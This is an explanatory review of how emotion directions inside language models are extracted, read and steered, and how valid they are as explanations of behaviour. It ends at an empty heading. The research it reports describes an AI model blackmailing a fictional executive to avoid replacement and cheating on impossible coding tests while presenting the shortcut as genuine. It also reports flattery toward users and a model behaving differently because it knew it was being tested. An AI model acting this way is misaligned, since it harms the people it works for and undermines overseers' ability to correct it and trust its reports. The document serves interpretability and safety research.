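# Using Emotion Directions Inside Language Models to Explain Their Behaviour: The Method and Its Validity

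## What an emotion direction is and how it is read

An emotion direction, which many papers call an emotion vector, is a direction in a language model's internal activity that researchers compute from text about one emotion, such as desperation, calm or fear. Researchers measure how far the model's activity points along this direction while the model works, and they also push the activity along it to see whether the model's behaviour changes. They hope to explain behaviour that the text alone does not explain, such as why a model cheats on a programming task, flatters a user, refuses a request or prefers one task to another.

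The method in its present form comes largely from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic computed directions for 171 emotions inside the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They state that their results do not show that the model feels anything. The separate question of measurement is whether a number labelled "desperate" tracks desperation or something that merely accompanies it, and whether what it tracks affects the model's behaviour.

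### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces about as long as a short word. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. For each token in the text, the model carries a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which it updates as the text passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back in, so after any layer the list is the sum of the token's starting values and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer also contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's list to another's. By the middle of the stack, the list at the last token of a prompt can therefore hold information about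 the whole prompt and about the answer to come.

The list has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, has 46 layers and 4,608 numbers per token at each layer. A single number need not mean anything by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers to match, and get identical outputs. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed proportions across all the numbers. Interventions work because the design is additive, so whatever enters the stream at one layer stays there for later layers unless one of them removes it.

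### The extraction recipe

Sofroniew and colleagues chose 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" and "worthless", and 100 one-line topics, such as a rejected scholarship application or a neighbour who wants to install a fence. For every pair of emotion and topic, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories of about a paragraph each in which a character feels the emotion, giving 205,200 stories in total and 1,200 per emotion. Because every emotion has the same topics, differences due to topic should largely cancel out when one emotion's stories are compared with the rest.

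The story prompt forbids the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the writer has to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. One story for "desperate" follows a man whose rent cheque has bounced and who takes his games console to a pawn shop, chewing the inside of his cheek until he tastes blood. Sofroniew and colleagues inspected ten stories for each of thirty emotions but did not publish how many passed. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, generated a new set with the same prompt and writing model, then ran the recipe on Gemma 2 27B. Hollowell, the only coder, judged that 298 of 300 sampled stories clearly depicted their emotion and found none that used its own label. The ban covers only words, so details such as unpaid rent and shaking hands stay in the text, and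 they appear more often for some of the 171 emotions than for others.

The next step is to run the model under study over the stories and record its residual stream at each layer. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the activity within a story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then averaged over all stories for that emotion. From this they subtracted the mean over all emotions. The result is a difference of means:

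v = (average activity on stories for one emotion) − (average activity over all emotions)

Because the method subtracts the average of all 171 emotions, the "desperate" direction represents how desperate differs from the average emotion, not how it differs from unemotional. The subtraction removes whatever all the stories share, which includes the features of English narrative prose but also any general emotional charge. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, subtract the average of the other emotions instead. With equal weights, this changes the length of v but not its direction. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) subtracts the average of neutral text in one of its methods, which compares each emotion with neutral text rather than with other emotions.

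These raw directions sometimes responded to things that had nothing to do with emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore had a model write emotionally neutral dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, on programming, factual questions and office work. They computed the principal components of the model's activity on these dialogues, meaning the directions along which that activity varies most, and kept enough of them to account for half the variance. They then removed those components from every emotion direction. If u₁ to uₖ are the components, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the cleaned direction is

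v − (v·u₁)u₁ − … − (v·uₖ)uₖ

where v·u is the dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. On Gemma the step took out 18% of the variance in the raw directions. In Claude it smoothed some of the jitter from token to token, and the qualitative findings held without it. Sofroniew and colleagues think that some confounds from the story set probably remain even so.

Most of their analyses use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and Hollowell matched this by using layer 31 of 46. Other groups have changed nearly every part of the method. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) uses only nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral stories, while Khan and colleagues use 7,417 short texts from GoEmotions, an existing emotion-labelled dataset, and average over the whole text.

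### Taking a reading

A reading is the number one gets by projecting the model's activity at a token onto an emotion direction. Writing h for the activity and ‖v‖ for the length of v, it is

reading = (h · v) / ‖v‖

Suppose a model's activity at each token consisted of only two numbers. These average (1.6, 1.8) on desperate stories and (1.0, 1.0) on all stories. The difference, (0.6, 0.8), has length one, so it needs no rescaling. If the activity at a token during some task is (2, 1), the reading is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.

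A reading of 2.0 is hard to interpret by itself, because readings have no natural zero or unit. It has to be compared with the direction's readings on other text. If those have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, then 2.0 is two standard deviations above the mean. Sofroniew and colleagues put some of their readings on this scale, using the mean and standard deviation from more than 6,000 transcripts. Two standard deviations is a realistic difference. In Gemma, the stories for an emotion read higher than ordinary text on that emotion's direction by a median of 2.08 standard deviations, and by 1.01 for the weakest of the 171 emotions. The choice of baseline matters, because a reading that is unusually high among customer-service chats may be ordinary among crime novels.

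Some results are cosine similarities, which also divide by the length of h and so range from −1 to 1. The activity (2, 1) has length 2.24, so its cosine similarity with the direction is about 0.89. Cosine similarity depends only on where the activity points, regardless of its overall size.

The cleaning step can change a reading. In the toy model, if the neutral dialogues had varied mainly in the first of the two numbers, removing that component would have turned the direction (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8). The same activity would then give a reading of 1.0 instead of 2.0, and that reading would need a new baseline.

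Readings on different emotions are far from independent. Hollowell found a cosine similarity of 0.987 between the directions for "afraid" and "scared" in Gemma, and 0.933 between "afraid" and "terrified". Activity that reads high on one of these directions will nearly always read high on the others. A study that attributes a behaviour to one emotion therefore also has to rule out similar emotions.

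### Valence and arousal

Valence and arousal, two properties psychologists have long used to describe human emotion, account for much of what the 171 directions have in common. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how intense or activated it is. Terror and excitement are both high in arousal but opposite in valence, while serenity is pleasant and low in arousal.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the main axes along which their directions differ. The first axis accounted for 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. Across 45 emotions that people had rated in a 1977 study, position on this axis correlated with rated pleasantness, or valence, at r = 0.81, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The second axis accounted for 15% of the variance and correlated with rated arousal at 0.66. Hollowell found corresponding correlations of 0.72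 and 0.67 on Gemma. The valence axis was stable across layers and smaller sets of emotions, but arousal appeared as a separate axis only in the later layers and with the full set of 171 emotions, and Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

Khan and colleagues build a valence direction by averaging the directions for joy, love, excitement and gratitude, then subtracting the average of the directions for sadness, anger, fear and disgust. Valence complicates explanations of behaviour, because an effect attributed to desperation could come from unpleasantness in general, which a dozen other directions share.

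### Steering and clamping

Reading leaves the model alone. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activity while the model runs, and so shifts every reading on that direction by the same amount. Clamping holds the reading at a chosen value, whatever it would otherwise have been. With d for the direction scaled to length one, r for the current reading, s for the strength of the push and c for the chosen value:

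steering: h becomes h + s·d

clamping: h becomes h + (c − r)·d

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses two one-sided versions of clamping. A cap lowers only readings above a threshold, and a floor raises only readings below one. Ablation removes the direction's component, which amounts to clamping the reading to zero. The operations give the following results when applied to the activity (2, 1) from the toy model.

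| Operation | Activity becomes | New reading |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with strength 0.5 | (2.3, 1.4) | 2.5 |
| Clamping to 1.2 | (1.52, 0.36) | 1.2 |
| Cap at 1.5 | (1.7, 0.6) | 1.5 |
| Floor at 1.5 | (2, 1), unchanged | 2.0 |
| Ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

Ablating an emotion direction sets its reading to zero, which is often not a neutral change. If the baseline reading is 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, zero is three standard deviations below the baseline. Clamping the reading to 1.2 would return the model to its usual state.

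Sofroniew and colleagues give steering strengths as a fraction of the average length of the residual stream at the layer in question. In their tests of misbehaviour, the strengths range from −0.1 to +0.1. A strength is hard to interpret until it is compared with how much the readings vary without steering. For example, if the average length were 20, a strength of 0.05 would add 1.0 to the reading at every steered token. If the readings had a standard deviation of 0.4, that would be a shift of two and a half standard deviations.

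The difference between adding a direction and holding its reading at a set value (clamping) grows over long outputs, because a model builds on its own earlier tokens. In *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026) pushed three text-to-speech models along a direction for speaking rate. At a strong setting for slow speech, addition left one of them unable to finish 92% of its utterances, whereas clamping at the same setting slowed the speech and every utterance ended. At moderate settings, the better method depended on the model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) clamped features of an earlier Claude model, found by a different technique. They usually had to go beyond the range the features reached on ordinary text to get interesting behaviour, and at extreme values the model produced nonsense.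 By contrast, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a direction for the model's default persona and only keeps the reading from leaving its typical range.

A direction that is easy to read at some layer may be useless for steering there. Verdini and colleagues could tell slow speech from fast at almost every layer of their three models, but interventions changed the speaking rate only at layers around the middle.

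### Earlier history

Hollowell recounts that the idea of feeling as a leading dimension of meaning is older than language models. In 1957 the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues reported that evaluation and activity, which are closely related to valence and arousal, are among the main factors in people's judgements of meaning. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network only to predict the next byte of text and found in it a single "sentiment neuron" that also influenced the output. In 2023 Tigges and colleagues found a sentiment direction in the residual stream of modern models. Around the same time, work known as representation engineering made difference-of-means directions a general tool. Zou and colleagues, for instance, found directions for several emotions and changed how often a model refused requests by steering along them. Sofroniew and colleagues built on this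 established method by extracting emotion directions on a larger scale and trying to explain misbehaviour with them.

### Behavioural questions

A behavioural question is about why a model does one thing when it could have done another. In one task that Sofroniew and colleagues use, for example, the model has to write a function that sums a list of numbers and passes a set of tests, one of which requires a speed that no honest solution can reach. The numbers in the test lists are evenly spaced, so a formula that works only for such lists will pass. In some runs the model reports that the requirement looks unreasonable, and in others it writes the formula and presents it as a genuine solution. One candidate explanation for the cheating is that the model was desperate, and Sofroniew and colleagues support it with readings and steering.

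Identifying the emotion in a text is much easier than explaining a model's behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of ten models as they processed people's descriptions of emotional events, to predict which of 13 emotions each description conveyed. Success at this task shows that the activity contains this information, but not that the model uses it for anything else, let alone that it affects a decision about cheating in a programming task where nobody has mentioned a feeling. To explain behaviour, an emotion direction must give meaningful readings on such unemotional text, and those readings must help explain what the model does next.

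Khan and colleagues found that eight emotion directions in two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family carried a lot of information about whether a tweet was positive or negative, but removing them had only a modest effect on the models' own answers. A classifier trained on readings from the eight directions told positive tweets from negative ones with 88.7% accuracy in one model and 90.7% in the other. When the researchers removed the whole space spanned by these directions, the models' own accuracy at the task fell by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than when they removed random spaces that disturbed the activity by a similar amount. The test was exploratory and used 600 tweets, and the models may also hold the same information in other directions.

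### Confounds, mediators and validity

Confounds and mediators are easy to mix up. A confound is something other than the emotion that affects both the reading and the behaviour. For example, fires that draw more fire engines also do more damage, but the size of the fire is a confound because it drives both. A mediator is a step in the causal chain. Salty food makes people drink more by making them thirsty, so thirst is the mediator. In the impossible programming task, repeated test failures might raise the "desperate" reading and separately leave the model with no option except cheating or giving up. The failures would then be a confound. Alternatively, the failures might activate a representation of desperation that makes cheating more likely, and that representation would be a mediator. A graph of readings against cheating could look the same in both cases.

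The remaining terms come from psychology. A construct is something a measure is meant to capture but that researchers cannot observe directly, such as intelligence, anxiety or desperation. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports the claim that the measure captures the construct, over plausible alternatives. For example, a mathematics exam made up of long word problems may turn out to measure reading ability. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this framework to directions inside language models, drawing on classic papers by Cronbach and Meehl (1955) and Campbell and Fiske (1959).

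A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing, as when an ear thermometer and a mouth thermometer give the same temperature for a child. It has discriminant validity if things that should not matter don't affect it. For example, a bathroom scale should show the same weight whatever colour shirt a person wears. Li and colleagues apply both criteria to a direction for good and bad outcomes in a text-based maze. If the direction tracks the outcome, its reading should be the same whether the maze program reports the score as a number or in a sentence. The reading should also be the same whether or not the model was warned of an event, provided the model could not avoid the event and now knows its result.

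They ask for two further kinds of evidence. The first is that a measure relates to other quantities as theory predicts, which they call nomological validity. For example, a thermometer is more credible as a measure of fever if its readings rise with infection and fall with recovery. The second, which they call causal validity, is that the model's choices depend on the direction when nobody is interfering with it. Changing the model's choices by altering the direction is not enough to show this, because the model may not normally use the direction to make those choices.

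## The case for using emotion directions to explain behaviour

The same behaviour can have different causes. A model that cheats on a programming task may have misunderstood the task, been rewarded in training for passing tests by any means, or taken a shortcut because it kept failing, as a person might. A transcript of the cheating is often consistent with all three explanations. Supporters of emotion directions think that measurements inside the model can help distinguish such causes.

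Sofroniew and colleagues base their case on how developers train models. A model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and it predicts better if it represents what the people in the text feel, because an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one. Developers then train it to play the part of an AI assistant. They cannot specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. In their summary for general readers, Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings shape the performance. They use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that resembles how a person acts under an emotion and depends on an internal representation of that emotion. They don't claim that emotions have a special status in the model. The same method should also yield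 directions for hunger or tiredness, but assistants express those much less often than enthusiasm or concern.

On this view, "the model cheated because it was desperate" is a testable claim. Observation supports it if the "desperate" reading is high when the model cheats. Experiment supports it if pushing the model's activations along the same direction produces more cheating and pushing against it produces less.

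Sofroniew and colleagues also propose using the readings to warn of misbehaviour. Desperation could precede misbehaviour in many situations, including ones that nobody thought of when writing a list of forbidden behaviours. Using a reading as a warning requires less evidence than using it as an explanation, because a reading that reliably rises before a model cheats would be useful even if it had no influence on the cheating.

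### Checks that the readings respond to meaning

Directions built from short stories are of little use unless they also work on other text. Sofroniew and colleagues tested theirs on a large collection of documents and chat logs and found that the passages with the highest readings illustrated the corresponding emotions. They also calculated which tokens each direction would favour if it were fed directly into the model's output step. The "desperate" direction favours "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt". The story prompt banned the word "desperate", so the link between that word and the situations in the stories must come from the model itself. "Bankrupt" may come more from the stories, several of which involve money trouble.

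Next, the researchers wrote twelve user messages that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, the user has been out of work for 18 months, has no savings and has just received an eviction notice. In another, a dog has died after 14 years. They took the readings at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply. The reading for the intended emotion generally stood out. The "loving" reading rose for all twelve messages, including those about a break-in and a stolen promotion. The researchers connect this with the model's tendency to answer with sympathy. A reading at this position can therefore reflect the coming reply as well as the user's situation. The messages also contain some emotional language, such as "I feel terrible" at the end of the one about guilt.

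A better test of meaning keeps the words fixed and changes a number. In one template, a user says they have taken a certain dose of Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, for back pain. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell. In another version, the user has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams, feels great, is no longer in pain and wants help getting more of the drug. Early layers showed no clear difference between the two prompts, but in later layers the "terrified" reading was higher for the larger dose, especially at the colon before the reply.

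The model must have combined the number with what it knows about the drug to produce this difference in the reading, because the emotional vocabulary is identical in both versions and the user is cheerful in both. The result does not show whether the direction represents fear or just danger, since the two rise together here.

Sofroniew and colleagues found the same division between early and late layers in other tests:

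- When a user reported not feeling an emotion, early layers still gave a positive reading on the emotion word. By the late layers, the reading had dropped to almost zero.
- When a user described a big anniversary party, the late-layer "happy" reading depended on whether an earlier sentence had said that the marriage was going well or badly, although the words about the party were the same.
- When a text described two people with different emotions and later referred back to one of them, the reading for that person's emotion rose again in later layers.

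They then checked whether readings before a reply predict the reply's emotional tone. They had the model write 20 tokens in reply to each of eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one expected of an assistant. Readings at the colon just before the reply correlated with average readings over the reply at r = 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. Much of the reply's tone therefore seems to be set before the model writes the first word.

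The directions could have captured the plots of the stories along with the emotions. To test this, the researchers asked the model "What just happened?" while steering it along each of twelve directions. The model replied that the conversation had only just begun, sometimes in a tone that suited the emotion, and did not invent events such as evictions or lost rings.

### Choosing between tasks

If emotion directions influence behaviour, readings of them should help predict a model's preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, from solving mathematical puzzles to planning a terrorist attack. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between the activities in every pair, presented in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. They then converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players based on their games against each other. Being trusted with something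 important was rated 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people 583.

In a separate prompt, the researchers asked how the model would feel about each activity and took readings on the words that described it. The "blissful" reading correlated with the activity's rating at 0.71 and the "hostile" reading at −0.74. These correlations do not show that the emotion representations affect the model's choices. The activities include stalking, fraud and mass killing, which a model trained to refuse such requests would avoid whether or not it used a representation of hostility.

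The researchers split the activities into two halves and steered only on the words describing activities in one half. Adding the "blissful" direction raised those activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, an activity that had won half its contests would now win about 77% or 15% of them, respectively. Across 35 emotion directions, the shift in ratings correlated at 0.85 with the original correlation between the direction's readings and the activities' ratings. Directions that had higher readings on activities the model preferred also tended to make it choose the steered activities more often. Supporters of the method look for this agreement between what a direction's readings correlate with and what steering with it does.

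However, the steering strength was 0.5, five times the maximum in the tests of misbehaviour. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people while adding "blissful" at strength 0.3, it called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it no longer mentioned fraud and wrote about brightening someone's day. The researchers acknowledge that strong steering may impair the model's understanding of what it is reading. Some of the shift in ratings may therefore have occurred because the model was choosing between a clearly described task and a vague impression of something pleasant.

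The results are also stronger evidence about valence than about particular emotions. The researchers had Claude rate how pleasant each of the 171 emotions is. Those ratings correlated at 0.76 with how well each emotion's readings predicted preference, so bliss may be linked to preference mainly because it is pleasant.

The same pattern was already present in the base model, the version trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, where the agreement between reading and steering was 0.87. But training also caused one large change in preference that the "hostile" and "blissful" readings do not capture. The base model rated being free from human oversight above translating text, whereas the finished model put it near the bottom of the list. The "hostile" reading for being free from oversight barely moved, from 0.012 to 0.011. The "blissful" reading fell by 0.006, but it fell about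 as much for working with a human as a partner, an activity that stayed near the top of the list.

### Blackmail

In the blackmail tests, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company, and has a private scratchpad for its reasoning. In one scenario it starts work at 4:53 pm and learns from the company's emails that a newer system will replace it at 5 pm. Only the chief technology officer, Kyle, can stop this, and Kyle is hiding an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues ran these tests on an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version was so aware that it was being tested that it did not blackmail anyone in this setting.

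The researchers followed the "desperate" reading through a transcript of a similar scenario. It was low during routine company news and rose sharply at an email in which Kyle begs a colleague to keep the affair secret. It was high again when the model wrote that seven minutes remained and chose blackmail, and it fell when the model went back to ordinary correspondence. The same direction therefore responded to both Kyle's desperation and the assistant's predicament.

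To test whether the readings correlate with blackmail more generally, the researchers wrote six variants of the prompt and ran each one fifty times. Variants that led to more blackmail had higher "desperate" and lower "calm" readings before the model replied. However, the 300 runs provide only six independent data points for this comparison, because a reading taken before the reply depends only on the prompt and is therefore the same in all fifty runs of a variant. With so few points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The variants also differ in content, so how threatening the prompt is could be a confound. Readings averaged over the replies do differ between runs, but the replies include the reasoning that leads to blackmail, so these readings are not evidence of a cause that came before that reasoning.

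Steering avoids the problem of differing prompts because researchers keep the prompt the same and change only the model's activity. The table gives the rates for one blackmail scenario and for the impossible list-summing task. All steering is at a strength of 0.05.

| Change to the model's activity | Runs with blackmail | Runs with cheating on the summing task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
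| "Desperate" added | 72% | 100% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% | 100% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | 0% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% | 0% |

These effects are large and go in the directions that the desperation account predicts. The model's reasoning also changed. With "desperate" added, it described itself as facing permanent destruction and concluded that it had to threaten Kyle. With "calm" subtracted, it wrote in capitals that the choice was blackmail or death.

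Adding the "happy" direction and adding the "sad" direction both reduced blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that pleasantness or unpleasantness alone does not drive the behaviour. The result supports a specific role for desperation, because sadness is also unpleasant but had the opposite effect to desperation. It also shows that adding a direction does not increase blackmail merely by disturbing the model. Disturbance could still explain some of the decreases, though, since blackmail takes planning, which many kinds of interference might disrupt.

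Adding the "angry" direction raised the blackmail rate up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate fell. At 0.1, the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it to bargain. Subtracting the "calm" direction at a strength of 0.1 often had the same result. Such disclosure doesn't count as blackmail, because the model no longer offers silence in exchange for its survival, so a lower blackmail rate at these strengths does not mean better behaviour.

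Subtracting the "nervous" direction made the model blackmail more often. Its responses became confident, expressed few moral doubts and justified the threat as good strategy. The researchers suggest that the model had lost its hesitation. That is plausible, but if the rate had gone down, someone could just as easily have said that a less nervous model feels less need to defend itself. Everyday psychology can explain many results after the fact, so predictions made before the experiment would be stronger evidence.

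Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for hidden emotions by generating dialogues in which a character feels one emotion but displays another, then computing directions for the concealed emotion. These "emotion deflection" directions responded to the act of concealment, for example when someone with every reason to be angry says that everything is fine. In a blackmail transcript, the reading on the anger deflection direction rose while the model wrote its politely worded threat, and the reading on the ordinary anger direction stayed low. Yet steering along the deflection directions had little or no effect on blackmail. A direction's reading can therefore rise during misconduct even if the direction has little influence on it, which is why supporters of the method rely so heavily on steering.

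### Cheating without visible emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues repeated the steering on seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5% of runs when they subtracted "desperate" at a strength of 0.1, and in about 70% when they added it at the same strength. Going from subtracting "calm" to adding it lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%. Most of the tasks showed this pattern, though the model cheated more readily on some than on others.

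The main argument for looking beyond the text comes from the summing task transcripts. With the "desperate" direction added, the model worked methodically, and nothing in its wording suggested desperation. It checked only ten entries before applying the formula for evenly spaced lists to lists of up to 100,000. With the "calm" direction subtracted, it cheated just as often, but its output included "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and speculation about whether it was supposed to cheat. Someone looking for signs of agitation would have caught only the second case.

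This shows that activity along an emotion direction can change behaviour without emotional words appearing in the output. It does not yet show that measuring this activity can reveal hidden pressure in ordinary use, because the researchers added the desperation themselves through steering. Evidence for that would be high readings in unsteered runs where the model appears composed but cheats, and lower readings in similar runs where it acts honestly.

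The researchers describe one unsteered run of this kind. The "desperate" reading was low during the first attempt, rose as the tests kept failing and was highest around the decision to use the formula. It fell when the tests passed, rose a little while the model checked its solution, and fell again. In another transcript, from a long programming session, the reading rose when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. The model's wording is businesslike in both cases, so the readings add information that a casual reader of the transcripts might miss.

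To find many of their illustrative examples, Sofroniew and colleagues ranked more than 6,000 transcripts by average reading on a direction and examined the top fifty. This is a good way to learn what makes a reading high, but it cannot show how often a high reading comes before misconduct or is a false alarm.

### Flattery and harshness

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested flattery, using conversations in which users make very unlikely claims and the model should disagree without being unkind. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" direction made the model more likely to go along with the user, although adding "calm" appeared to reduce blackmail and cheating in other tests. Subtracting these directions reduced flattery but made the replies harsher. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made the replies harsher, with mixed effects on flattery.

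In one conversation, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, the model politely explained coincidence and selective memory and suggested testing the belief with a dated, sealed painting. With "loving" added at a strength of 0.1, it referred to the user's "gift" and encouraged them to paint with hope. With "loving" subtracted, it made roughly the same points as it did without steering, but more bluntly. With "calm" subtracted, it swore, wrote that the user was having a breakdown and demanded that they see a psychiatrist at once.

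Readings from unsteered replies fit this pattern. When a user said that a dead grandfather was communicating through flickering lights, the "loving" reading was high while the model acknowledged the comfort this gave and lower when it began to disagree. The researchers conclude that developers should aim for a balance of emotions, or try to separate warmth from agreement, rather than simply strengthen the pleasant emotions.

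They also compared the base model with the finished one. When a user called the model basically perfect, the finished version replied more bluntly, and its readings were lower on "jubilant" and "ecstatic" and higher on "brooding" and "gloomy". But training shifted the readings in nearly the same way on neutral questions, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two sets of shifts, so the gloomier readings do little to explain the blunter response to praise.

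Other researchers have since used open models to study why positive emotion and flattery go together. Directions such as "happy" and "loving" may contain an element of approval-seeking that causes the flattery. To test this in Qwen 2.5 32B, the researchers averaged the directions for happy, loving and proud into one positive direction, and those for approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing into a compliance direction. The two overlap considerably, so they subtracted from each the part it shared with the other, using the same kind of projection that removes neutral components from emotion directions. They then steered the model with what remained.

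The experiment used 100 prompts, including delusions, bad business plans and pseudoscience, and another model judged the replies. Qwen gave flattering replies about 20% of the time without steering and up to about 80% of the time with the full compliance direction added. With the part it shared with the positive direction removed, the compliance direction no longer increased flattery, and the rate was about 18%. The positive direction still increased flattery without the part it shared with the compliance direction. Results for Gemma 3 27B were similar.

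The result counts against approval-seeking as the explanation. The researchers also say that the remaining compliance direction lowers flattery, but a difference of two percentage points on 100 prompts could easily be chance. It is also unclear what this direction still represents after so much has been removed from it. People-pleasing may be partly a pleasant state, in which case the subtraction removes part of what the researchers wanted to isolate. The increase in harshness was only partly replicated, since subtracting the positive direction made Qwen harsher but not Gemma.

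### Whose emotion, and for how long

An emotion direction responds to whatever emotion is relevant to the current words and the ones about to follow. If the model writes a story about a frightened character, the readings follow that character's fear, and they may return to the assistant's own tone when the story ends. Sofroniew and colleagues found nothing in their readings comparable to the way a person who receives terrible news usually stays sad for a while, even while reading something cheerful.

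The directions are not specific to the assistant either. The researchers generated dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion, and computed separate directions for the current speaker's emotion and for the other party's. The directions for the current speaker were much the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and were nearly at right angles to those for the other party. Replacing the human and the assistant with two unnamed people made little difference.

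Steering showed that the two kinds of direction have different effects. When a user said hello and the researchers added the direction for the speaker's own fear, the model wrote that it did not know what to do and needed help. When they added the direction for the other party's fear, the model assured the user that they were safe. Anyone using an emotion to explain a reply therefore has to establish whose emotion the direction represents.

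A lasting emotional state might exist that the story-based directions don't detect. To look for one, Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier on dialogues that stated a character's emotion at the outset. The character then expressed the emotion, hid it, talked about a neutral topic, wrote a story with a different mood or discussed somebody else's feelings. The classifier used the model's activity during the character's lines to choose among 15 emotions, so guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On dialogues it had not seen, it was right 39% of the time for neutral topics and between 71% and 83% in the other four situations.

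The classifier then failed on natural text. Its readings were very low overall, and the passages with the highest readings had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers think it had probably learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues. Its high accuracy on unseen examples was misleading because those examples came from the same generator as the training data.

This failure does not rule out lasting states. The model might represent them in a form that a single direction cannot capture, or leave the information at earlier tokens and retrieve it through attention when needed. It could then behave consistently over a long task without any reading staying high throughout. But the readings show only that a representation of desperation was active at certain tokens, which is not enough to support "The model was desperate during the task", since that suggests a continuous condition.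 Sofroniew and colleagues also stress that blackmail and cheating must involve many other representations, so desperation could be at most a partial explanation.

### Reading testimony that another model wrote

Some researchers use the directions only to describe text. In *Reading Between The Lines*, Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that lets lawyers practise questioning witnesses before a trial. They wanted to know whether a simulated witness's manner changes over a long session as a real witness's does. They compared 55 transcripts of real testimony, from ten witnesses in lawsuits over opioid painkillers, with 100 simulated sessions based on the same ten people, with each person played in ten styles, such as nervous, combative or cooperative.

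Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the simulated testimony, but Vetticaden and colleagues took their readings in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They computed 23 emotion directions in Llama, using 125 stories for each. On new stories, the correct emotion had an average rank of 3.9 out of 23, compared with the 12 expected by chance. They then ran the real and simulated answers through Llama, took readings for each answer and divided every session into 20 stages to compare sessions of different lengths.

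The rises and falls in the real and simulated sessions correlated at 0.148 on average, which is weak but higher than in any of the 1,000 comparisons in which the researchers shuffled the order of the stages. That test probably makes the result look firmer than it is, because emotional tone tends to change gradually, and two gradual curves will resemble each other by chance more often than the jagged ones that shuffling produces. The readings also varied much less for the simulated witnesses. In the researchers' example pair, they ranged from about 0.05 to 0.30 for the real witness and from about 0 to 0.08 for the simulated one.

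Vetticaden and colleagues call the analysis a proof of concept rather than a validated measure of a witness's emotions, and they recommend comparing the readings with human judgements of demeanour. Even if the two agreed, the readings would not explain why a witness gave a particular answer. The readings show how Llama represents the emotional content of a transcript, but Llama wrote none of the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the simulated testimony, but nobody took readings of its internal activity, and the real testimony came from people.

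## The view that the directions register situations, not emotions

The results from Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit the claim that a representation of desperation helps cause cheating, but they may fit an explanation without emotions equally well. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that models represent practical features of a situation, such as how tight the constraints are, how likely it is that someone is watching, how many actions remain open and whether a mistake would be reversible. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a model that learns from their writing will associate having no way out with desperation. A direction derived from stories about desperate characters would then capture part of the model's representation of having no way out, and researchers would call it "desperate" only because they were looking for emotions.

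On this view, the model continues whatever pattern fits the situation. An agent running out of options takes extreme measures, an agent with good tools and a clear path presses ahead, and an agent that has broken a rule under observation hides it. Peiris, an astrophysicist at the University of Cambridge, contrasts this with the "functional emotions" view of Sofroniew and colleagues, in which the emotion representations themselves drive the behaviour. Both views predict that the "desperate" reading will rise as tests keep failing and that steering will often work. Peiris looks for evidence that could distinguish them in Anthropic's April 2026 report on testing a more capable model, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

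### What emotion readings cannot register

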